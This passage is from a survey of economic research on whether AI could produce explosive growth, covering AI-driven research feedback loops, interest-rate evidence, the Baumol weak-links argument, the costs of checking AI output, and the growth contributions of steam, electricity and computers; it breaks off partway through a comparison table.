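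Data could have a similar effect to research. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), firms collect data as they produce goods and use it to train machines for more tasks. Once the economy can also add capital, growth becomes explosive even if each additional piece of data helps much less than the last. Wages stagnate in the long run because workers supply the data that trains the machines that replace them.

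### Whether AI research now sustains its own acceleration

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, so researchers can try to measure this feedback directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether it is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They multiply three numbers:

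strength of the loop = return to research × rise in research effort per unit of AI capability × rise in AI capability from better algorithms

If the result is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one. They put the return to research at about one, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. Multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

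The paper estimates that each point has added about 9 per cent to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, which is what a gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to over 16 points. At that rate the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

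However, an average since early 2025 could miss a recent change, and the loop appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of research.

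Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models where present trends would lead and finds that AI progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations. In his model, AI must become able to do more research tasks and to do them with less computing power. If it only learned more tasks, the company developing it would have to spread the same chips over more work. If it only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would limit progress. For progress to keep accelerating, the return to research must exceed one for both kinds of improvement. His central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but either could be below one.

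These results are compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop so far and Tadepalli extends the trends indefinitely. Neither result is a forecast of GDP. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer in minutes, but improve slowly at running a hospital or managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and note that Trammell and Korinek largely set the distinction aside in their survey. Self-sustaining AI research would make full automation more likely, but companies would still have to build the machines.

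### Economic trends and interest rates

Signs of explosive growth might appear in economic statistics before it arrived. William Nordhaus tested for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). As machines replace people, capital should earn a rising share of income and grow faster than output, computers and software should make up more of the capital stock, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and the importance of computing had both risen, but so slowly that, if the trends continued, explosive growth would be many decades away.

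Nordhaus's data come from before ChatGPT, so the results may be out of date. The tests also look for gradual change, so they would give little warning if machines went from doing some tasks to doing nearly all of them within a few years. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, automation itself makes capital a good substitute for labour across the economy, so capital does not need to be one beforehand. The negative results are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun, but weaker evidence about what more capable AI would do.

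Interest rates should reflect what investors expect, and not only what has already happened. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. To attract savings, borrowers would have to offer high interest. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is:

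real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly an additional dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is one and impatience is 1 per cent, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Investors who expected AI to wipe out humanity would save less, which should also raise rates. Long-term real rates have stayed in low single figures, so the three economists conclude that investors do not expect either outcome in the next few decades.

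This is good evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth, but it can't rule out a modest chance. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that growth will explode well before a 30-year bond matures. If it did, the repayment would be worth almost nothing to them, because they would already be rich. The bond should therefore sell for about 10 per cent less, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. Nobody could separate that from the other influences on interest rates. A 50 per cent chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be much easier to notice.

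Investors could also be wrong, or might never have considered the question. If most of the gains went to a few owners, everyone else would have less reason to stop saving. Explosive growth after the 2050s would hardly affect today's 30-year bonds.

### Regulation, experiments and construction

Governments could prevent explosive growth by limiting the training of large AI models, keeping AI out of courts and hospitals, or restricting the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last for decades in every major country, because a country would gain so much by dropping them. They liken AI to nuclear weapons, which have spread despite arms control, rather than to nuclear power, which regulation has held back. They also cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating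 and restricting exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and plans.

That example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but Britain was not trying to slow its own industrialisation. Local opposition is already slowing AI in the United States. It led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Unlike the spread of a chatbot, a thirtyfold increase in factories and data centres would require building permits.

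The need to run experiments could also slow growth. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments rather than the final training of its models. A million machine researchers would make little progress if they had to queue for the same chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but its findings were inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out the limit on computing power. Outside AI, drug and crop trials take months or years however many researchers there are. Such delays would reduce λ in the idea equation. If they lowered λ ÷ φ from 0.32 to 0.1, growth would accelerate only if doubling the number of machines raised output by at least 87 per cent.

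At 30 per cent growth, a country would also have to double its stock of machines, buildings and power stations in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's economy sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached about 15 per cent, and they think AI could help double that peak. They also calculate that delays of a few years between investment and finished equipment would reduce growth only slightly. But China was catching up with richer countries and could buy or copy existing equipment. A frontier economy would have to design new kinds of machines and factories while building them at twice China's fastest pace.

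Land and sunlight would not be the first limits. Cities and other built-up areas cover less than 2 per cent of the Earth's habitable land. Even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, there would be room for output to grow more than fiftyfold, which would take about 15 years at 30 per cent a year. People use only about a ten-thousandth as much energy as the planet receives from the sun, though turning sunlight into usable power is a separate problem.

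Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of their nine objections is to prevent explosive growth on its own:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth (%) |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33 |
| Shortages of land, energy or capital | 10–33 |
| Slow automation of the hardest tasks | 10–33 |
| AI too unreliable to use without supervision | 10–33 |
| GDP statistics that miss the growth | 10–33 |
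| Research even harder than estimated | 1–10 |
| A preference for goods and services from people | 1–10 |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10 |
| Limits set by physics | 1–10 |

They conclude that if AI can do most or all human work this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not. Davidson put the probability at 30 per cent, on a similar condition. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of only 3.5 per cent annual growth by 2050, even with rapid progress in AI.

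Erdil and Besiroglu also call any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low, but their own table does not support so firm a minimum. If the nine objections were independent, using the middle of each range in the table would leave a 24 per cent chance that none of them prevented explosive growth, and using the top would leave only 9 per cent. Their estimate is higher because they think AI powerful enough to overcome one obstacle would probably overcome the others. That is plausible for engineering problems, which more and better researchers can solve. It is less convincing for regulation, since more powerful AI could also give governments more reason to restrict it.

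## Whether tasks that stay human hold back the whole economy

Many economists treat slow automation of the hardest tasks as the main constraint on explosive growth, though it is only one of nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu list. These economists expect the work that still needs people to limit how fast the whole economy grows, however cheap everything else becomes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this idea.

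### The Baumol effect

The American economist William Baumol described the problem in the 1960s, using live performance as his example. Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more in an hour. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay or too few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep wanting both, they spend a growing share of their money on concerts. Through this process, known as the Baumol effect, the products of industries with fast productivity growth become relatively cheap and make up less of total spending, so the economy's average productivity growth depends increasingly on the slow industries.

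Suppose spending is initially split equally between an industry whose productivity grows by 10 per cent a year and one whose productivity grows by 1 per cent, and people use the two products in fixed proportion. With a constant workforce, the economy at first grows by 5.3 per cent a year. After 20 years the fast industry receives only 15 per cent of spending, and growth is 2.3 per cent. After 40 years growth is 1.3 per cent, although productivity in each industry is still growing as fast as before.

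William Nordhaus tested for this effect in US industry data from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). When an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year slower than average, its relative price rose about one percentage point a year faster. Output also grew more slowly in those industries, but their share of the economy still rose, which lowered overall productivity growth. The tests are good evidence that cheap goods did not replace expensive services in that period, but they include no case in which a large industry's output became nearly free.

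### What happens when some tasks become free

The effect of the slow tasks on the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other tasks can replace them. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, one on each of 100 tasks, and AI then does 50 of the tasks at no cost. The 50 freed workers move to the remaining tasks, leaving two workers on each.

With an elasticity of zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportion. The remaining tasks produce twice as much, machines raise their output to match, and total output doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited output from the automated tasks also partly makes up for the scarcity of the others. That alone would double total output, and the extra workers in the remaining tasks double it again, so output quadruples.

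Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general formula for this case. If f is the share of tasks that become free and σ is the elasticity of substitution:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − f))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

They also give a version in which the freed workers produce nothing elsewhere, which changes the exponent to σ ÷ (1 − σ). The table shows the economy's new size as a multiple of its original size.

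| Share of tasks that become free | Workers don't move, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 100 |

Making 2 per cent of tasks free therefore raises output by 2 to 4 per cent in total, which would be hard to notice over a decade. Making half of them free over 20 years adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth if there is no substitution at all (an elasticity of zero), and about 7 points with an elasticity of 0.5. Even the lower figure would more than double the US growth rate for those two decades.

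The example generously assumes that a freed accountant can wire a house as well as an existing electrician, and that the remaining work needs only people. If electricians also need vans, tools and houses to wire, output can double only once the economy has more of those too.

Whether workers move to the tasks that stay human matters more than the elasticity, which explains why some published estimates are surprisingly small. Jones and Tonetti calculate that doing all cognitive work for free, which they value at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only about 18 per cent. A similar calculation in Jones's 2026 survey, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), gives a 19 per cent gain from replacing half of the economy's inputs. That result matches the formula for workers who don't move, with an elasticity of 0.2. If they all moved and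 worked equally well, the same elasticity would make the economy 2.4 times as large. The small figures are reasonable estimates for the first few years, when a redundant analyst may not find another job, but poor ones for 20 years. Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their growth model.

### Growth when automation continues

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models how gradual automation affects growth. Production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, so doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. People do all the tasks at first, and each year machines take over some of those people still do. Neither machines nor people get better at any given task, so the gains come from concentrating people on fewer tasks.

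If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a constant rate:

growth in output per worker ≈ automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

With an automation rate of 2 per cent and an elasticity of 0.3, the model gives growth of about 2.9 per cent a year. Newly automated tasks add to capital's share of income, but the tasks machines already do keep getting cheaper and take a smaller share of spending, so owners of capital do not end up with all the income. The model can therefore explain why growth and the division of income stayed fairly stable through two centuries of automation.

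The three economists found that growth could become explosive if machines took over all the work in both production and research. If some steps in research stay slow, they limit the supply of ideas, just as slow industries limit output.

### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, quantify this kind of model. They call the scarce tasks "weak links", an idea from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

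They use official US data for private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries over shorter periods. There are no statistics on which tasks firms have automated, so the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate the share of each task that machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did each year.

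Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. People hardly improved. As Jones and Tonetti point out, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay than a graduate was in 1950. If firms had kept using these better machines only for the tasks that machines did in 1950, TFP growth since then would have been 87 per cent lower.

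The ChatGPT estimates are weak evidence for such precise results. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of an earlier presentation, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The general finding that growth came from giving machines more tasks is more believable than any of these percentages.

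Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Studies of substitution between capital and labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower because those studies also capture some switching from people to machines. The history of computers also suggests a low elasticity. Their share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so many more that the share rose.

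Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. One version continues the past pace of private business, and the other assumes machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. The table shows growth rates for income per person.

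| | Past pace continues | All machines improve at the computer industry's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement relative to people (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth at the start, 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Result by about 2060 | Income 13% above the old trend | Income without limit, unless some essential tasks always need people |

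If the past pace continues, growth accelerates very slowly, and for 75 years it looks the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 per cent of them forever. Even at the computer industry's pace, explosive growth is about 40 years away because machines must first take over the last human tasks.

The slow version is not evidence for a permanent ceiling, because it sits almost exactly on the line between stable and explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti measure how strongly growth feeds on itself:

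strength of feedback ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Growth eventually explodes if this quantity is above one. With people improving by 0.5 per cent a year, an automation rate of 1.7 per cent and output growth of 3 per cent, it is about 0.98. An elasticity of 0.5 would raise it to 1.3. Even then, a rough formula in the paper puts the explosion more than 150 years away, so the elasticity determines whether growth ever explodes but has less effect on growth over the next few decades.

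The full model gives a feedback strength of 0.95 and a long-run growth rate of 19 per cent a year if the past pace continues, though only after a very long transition. That rate is proportional to population growth, which is 1 per cent a year in the model. It would be about 6 per cent with the 0.3 per cent population growth that CBO projects for the next decade, and about 2 per cent with the 0.1 per cent that CBO projects afterwards.

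The computer version already seems to overstate current growth, since the US economy has grown by an average of only 2.4 per cent a year over the past five years, before subtracting population growth. The figures are also still changing. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post about a talk by Jones, the fastest scenario now reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040.

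### Jones's survey

Jones (2026) makes the same argument for a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one.

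The survey also notes that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, as electric light, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Many of these inventions also made research easier. Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published the survey, suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent.

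That record is a good reason to doubt that another invention of the same kind would change the trend, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can do most human work. Past inventions took over some tasks and left the rest to people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation took over about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. The record shows how the economy grows at that pace, and the dispute is about whether AI will automate tasks faster.

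### Whether people and firms can work around the scarce tasks

Elasticities measured over a few years may understate how easily some tasks can replace others over decades. A firm with expensive electricians and cheap software can do little to replace one with the other this year, but over 20 years builders could redesign houses to need less wiring on site. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.7 instead of 0.3, making half of all tasks free would multiply output by 10 instead of 2.7.

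The models already account for part of this objection. Jones and Tonetti let machines replace people completely within each task, so capital substitutes for labour much more easily in their model than 0.3 suggests. The model of Farboodi and colleagues has the same feature. But neither model shows that firms can do without the tasks that machines can't perform. Showing that would take direct evidence that firms redesign work to avoid those tasks, and the falling income share of computers suggests that such redesign has been limited so far.

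Consumers can also shift to what machines make. A string quartet still needs four musicians, but a recording lets millions hear it, and most listening is now to recordings. If AI made entertainment, software and advice almost free, consumers might spend more time on those and buy fewer services from human workers. Jones and Tonetti do not really test this. They treat inventions as new ways of doing a fixed list of tasks, as when a tractor replaces an ox. They tried a version with new products and say it gave many of the same predictions, but they do not report its results.

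Nordhaus's results are evidence against a large shift, because the slow industries' share of spending rose for half a century while other goods kept getting cheaper. People also can't replace food, housing or nursing with films. Conversable Economist adds that AI cannot create land or natural resources, so some scarcity would remain even if consumers no longer wanted any human services.

### Whether robots remove the remaining tasks

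Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to stay human for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

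The blogger accepts most of the model but disputes its timing. The blogger argues that once robots can do general physical work, growth no longer depends on any human task, so the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks stops mattering. Growth would then be limited by things like energy.

The evidence for 2030 is weak. The post relies on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, but those are mainly software tasks, and the author asserts without evidence that the trend extends to physical work. The author's point about Jones and Tonetti's data is stronger. The data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they would barely show an acceleration caused by recent AI.

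### Whether automation can outrun the constraint

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks from tasks not yet automated, if automation advances quickly enough.

The table uses the formula from the worked example to give the share of the remaining human tasks that machines would have to take over each year. The calculation assumes that displaced workers move to the tasks that remain, machines do the automated tasks for free, and people get no better at the tasks they still do.

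| Growth in output per worker (% a year) | Automation rate needed, σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 23% | 17% | 12% |

With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 per cent would require automation at ten times the historical rate of 1.7 per cent. At that rate, people would do about 16 per cent of the tasks they do today after ten years, and about 2 per cent after 20. Growth of 5 per cent would require twice the historical rate, which is less than the 4.2 per cent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry.

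Even if some tasks always had to be done by people, the economy could grow very fast for a while. If those tasks made up a twentieth of today's human work, output could still rise twentyfold, even if automated work could not substitute for any of them. Spread over 20 years, that is 16 per cent a year. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, so these tasks would limit the eventual size of the economy rather than its growth in the meantime.

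The 2026 models differ on whether automation would keep up such a pace. Farboodi and colleagues find that scarcity helps automation at first. When a task that machines do poorly is in short supply, more resources go to it, which produces more data for training machines to do it. But unless the economy can also add capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at an ever lower percentage rate, and growth from automation fades. Automation can also advance quickly in a few data-rich industries while others are held back until useful data reaches them.

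### Checking AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the last constraint will be people's capacity to check AI's work. The cost of producing work falls with the cost of computing, but the cost of checking it depends on human time. This would explain why chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code spread first, since users can judge their output in seconds. Judging a bridge design or a year-long research project takes far longer.

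If every piece of work needs checking by a person, and checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, one person can approve ten times as much work as they used to do, so output can rise at most tenfold. If checking takes half as long as the work did, output can at most double.

Catalini and colleagues expect fewer people to be good at checking AI's work. People learn to judge work by doing it, and companies that automate junior jobs stop training future experts. Having one AI system check another saves time, but both may miss the same errors.

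But companies can skip the checking, and Catalini and colleagues think competition will push them to. Measured output would then grow very fast while hidden faults accumulated, a result they call a "hollow economy". Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the value of what AI produces than to expect slow GDP growth. The need for checking would limit GDP if customers, courts or insurers refused unchecked work, which is plausible for medicine but less so for advertising. The paper's case is theoretical, and it is unclear how fast checking costs will fall.

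### Evidence that would separate the two sides

GDP figures will not resolve the dispute soon, because growth of 2 or 3 per cent over the next few years is consistent with both a lasting constraint and an explosion in the 2040s. The share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year would be more informative. If workplace observations showed that share to be 5 per cent or more, with physical tasks included, weak links could not keep growth near 2 per cent for long unless displaced workers failed to find productive work. If the share stayed near 2 per cent despite much better AI, Jones and Tonetti's slow path would look right.

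The share of income going to AI would show how easily it replaces other inputs. As AI gets cheaper, its share should fall if the elasticity of substitution is below one and rise if it is above one. The trend can take years to appear, since computers' share rose during the late-1990s boom before falling for two decades.

Pay would help to show whether people remain the scarce input. If they do, pay for electricians and carers should rise quickly, and people who lose office jobs should move into that work. If robots are taking over that work, pay for it should stagnate even as more of it gets done. Immigration rules and licensing also affect pay, so evidence from several countries would be most convincing.

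The earliest test is the progress of robots. Bayesian Investor's timetable requires machines that match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. If by the early 2030s robots still can't rewire an old building at a price competitive with an electrician's, the forecast of 30 per cent growth by 2040 loses most of its support, though explosive growth could still come later.

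## What steam, electricity and computers added to growth

Models of automation usually treat all machines alike, but economic historians have estimated how much particular technologies added to growth. The three most often compared with AI are steam power in Britain, and electricity and computers in the United States. Each spread through the leading economy of its time, so they are the best available precedents for AI in a leading economy today.

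### Crediting growth to one technology

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied the same growth accounting to all three technologies. Crafts, a British economic historian, adds up three gains:

technology's contribution = gain from investing in it + gain from making it more efficiently + gain from using it in new ways

The gain from investing in equipment is the equipment's share of national income times the growth rate of its stock. In the late 1990s, computer hardware accounted for 1.8 per cent of US income and the stock grew by about 36 per cent a year, so it added about 0.018 × 36 = 0.65 percentage points to annual growth. The gain from making the equipment is TFP growth in the industries that produce it, weighted by their share of output.

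The third gain, which economists call a spillover, is whatever users get beyond the normal return on what they paid, for instance by reorganising a factory. Because it is mixed in with all other TFP growth, economists can only infer it, usually by checking whether the industries that adopted the technology fastest also improved fastest.

These estimates measure how much growth came through a technology, not how much slower growth would have been without it. If nobody had invented railways, investors would have put some of the money spent on them into canals. The estimates therefore tend to overstate what a technology added, although any spillovers they miss would make them too low.

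### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British growth for the next sixty years. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that it added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. Railways accounted for 0.26 points of that peak, and engines in mills, mines and factories for the other 0.12.

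Crafts measures investment in engines by the growth of horsepower per worker, and the gain from better engines by the fall in the cost of power. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 after inflation. This saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8 per cent of GDP, on the 9.7 million horsepower in use by the end of the period. Spread over forty years, the saving equals about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

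Steam took so long to matter because early engines were expensive to run. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do the same work as the older Newcomen engine did with 30, but water power was still cheaper for most users. By the middle of the nineteenth century, high-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds, but they required stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. In 1830 Britain had 160,000 horsepower of steam, no more than it had of water power, and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

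This helps explain why growth in the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. British GDP grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831, but additional workers contributed 0.8 points of that, additional capital 0.6 and TFP only 0.3. Output per worker rose by about 0.4 per cent a year. Economists once thought TFP grew by 1.3 per cent a year in the early nineteenth century, but later research lowered the estimate. New machines transformed a few industries that were too small to raise the national average by much.

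Steam may also have helped industries in ways not counted in these figures. Before 1850 this effect was probably small, because inventors developed the major textile machines for other sources of power. Crafts (2001) calculates an upper limit by crediting steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860, which adds 0.22 points a year. After 1850, smoother-running engines and steamships probably brought larger spillovers, but he gives no figure for them. Steam's peak contribution could therefore have been well above 0.4 points.

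### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Electricity had a shorter delay. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan produced light bulbs in 1879, and the first central power stations opened soon afterwards, but the main boost to US growth came about 40 years later. The economist Paul David made this delay famous with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that new technology and disappointing productivity could occur together, as they had in the early decades of electricity.

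David's explanation was that factories were slow to electrify. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which quotes him, notes that electric lighting and motors did not reach the 50 per cent mark until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all its machines through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but kept the same cramped building. Giving each machine its own motor made much larger gains possible, because factories could then spread over a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials more easily and use lighter buildings. But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to pay for a new one.

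The results of electrification appeared in the 1920s. The economist John Kendrick estimated that TFP growth in US manufacturing rose from 0.5 per cent a year between 1899 and 1919 to 5.3 per cent between 1919 and 1929. Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy from 1899 to 1929, and 0.98 points in the 1920s alone.

About 0.7 of the 0.98 points is a spillover from redesigned factories. It comes from work by David and Gavin Wright, who found that TFP growth sped up most in the industries that adopted separate motors fastest. Their result implies that the motors added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing, which was about 30 per cent of the economy. Without this spillover, electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls to about 0.3 points. The industries that bought motors may also have been improving for other reasons, so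 the comparison is only suggestive.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, repeated the exercise with better data on 38 industries and found a much smaller effect. They estimated that electricity added 0.23 points a year to TFP growth in the 1920s, including 0.16 from spillovers. This excludes the gain from investing in electrical equipment, which Crafts had earlier estimated at about 0.23 points. The two add up to roughly 0.46 points, or half of Crafts's original figure.

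They also question the importance that the economist Robert Gordon gives to a few "great inventions". Gordon estimates that US TFP grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, compared with 0.46 per cent from 1890 to 1920 and 0.64 per cent from 1970 to 2014. He attributes this "one big wave" to four groups of inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications and entertainment.

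Bakker and his co-authors find that the industries linked to these inventions supplied just under 40 per cent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Nearly half of that came from shops and wholesalers, which benefited from lorries and telephones but also improved in other ways. Wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming contributed most to TFP growth overall. Some of what earlier economists had counted as TFP growth came from better-educated workers. The share of 14- to 17-year-olds in high school rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938. Allowing for the improvement in education lowers estimated TFP growth over the period from Kendrick's 1.7 per cent a year to 1.3 per cent.

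The revision makes electricity a weaker precedent for a large AI boom. Productivity grew quickly in the interwar years, but many industries were improving at once, helped by schooling, research and strong competition.

### Computers from 1995 to 2004

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel, who developed the standard growth accounting for computers, explained that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth, however quickly they improved.

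US labour productivity growth then doubled in the mid-1990s and halved after 2004. The next table gives estimates from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013), which covers computers, software, communications equipment and the chips inside them. All figures are percentage points a year for nonfarm business.

| Source of growth | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
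|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making it more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total credited to information technology | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Total labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

The 0.90 points of TFP growth in the rest of business include any gains from using computers in new ways, but nobody has established how large those gains were. The industries that used computers most contributed much of the acceleration, and studies of individual firms found that reorganising work around computers brought gains after a delay. Both findings suggest that such gains were real. But a study of US industries from 1974 to 1991 found no clear link between investment in computers and TFP growth, and part of the late-1990s surge may have been due to a strong business cycle.

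Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that information technology added 1.07 percentage points a year to growth from 1995 to 1998, less than Oliner and Sichel had estimated. Crafts explains that Jorgenson and Stiroh used a broader measure of income, which includes the services people get from cars and appliances they own. Income from computers was therefore a smaller share of the total.

All three kinds of gain shrank after 2004. Firms added computers more slowly, which cut the contribution from investment by about half. The contribution from making computers fell by more, because technical progress slowed in each branch of the industry and companies moved production abroad. By 2012, the share of US business output that came from making hardware, communications equipment and chips had fallen by more than 70 per cent from its peak in 2000. Americans could still buy better computers, but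 other countries got more of the productivity gain from making them.

The fall in TFP growth outside the computer industry reduced growth by almost as much, 0.84 percentage points a year. One plausible reason is that reorganising a business mainly raises productivity once, rather than year after year, since a retailer can computerise its stock control only once.

Gordon concluded that the information technology revolution was largely over. Byrne and colleagues disagreed, because chips were still improving quickly and official price statistics probably missed part of that progress. They projected labour productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year, or about 2.5 per cent if faster progress in computing spread to other industries. Output per hour grew by 1.6 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, below both projected rates.

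### The three technologies compared

The table below lists the main estimates. Each delay starts with Watt's patent, the first power stations or the first microprocessors, and ends with the period when the technology had its greatest effect.

| Technology and source | Period | Contribution (points a year) | Gains included | Delay to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain (Crafts) | 1760–1830 | 0.01–0.02 | Investing, making | |
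| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | Investing, making | |
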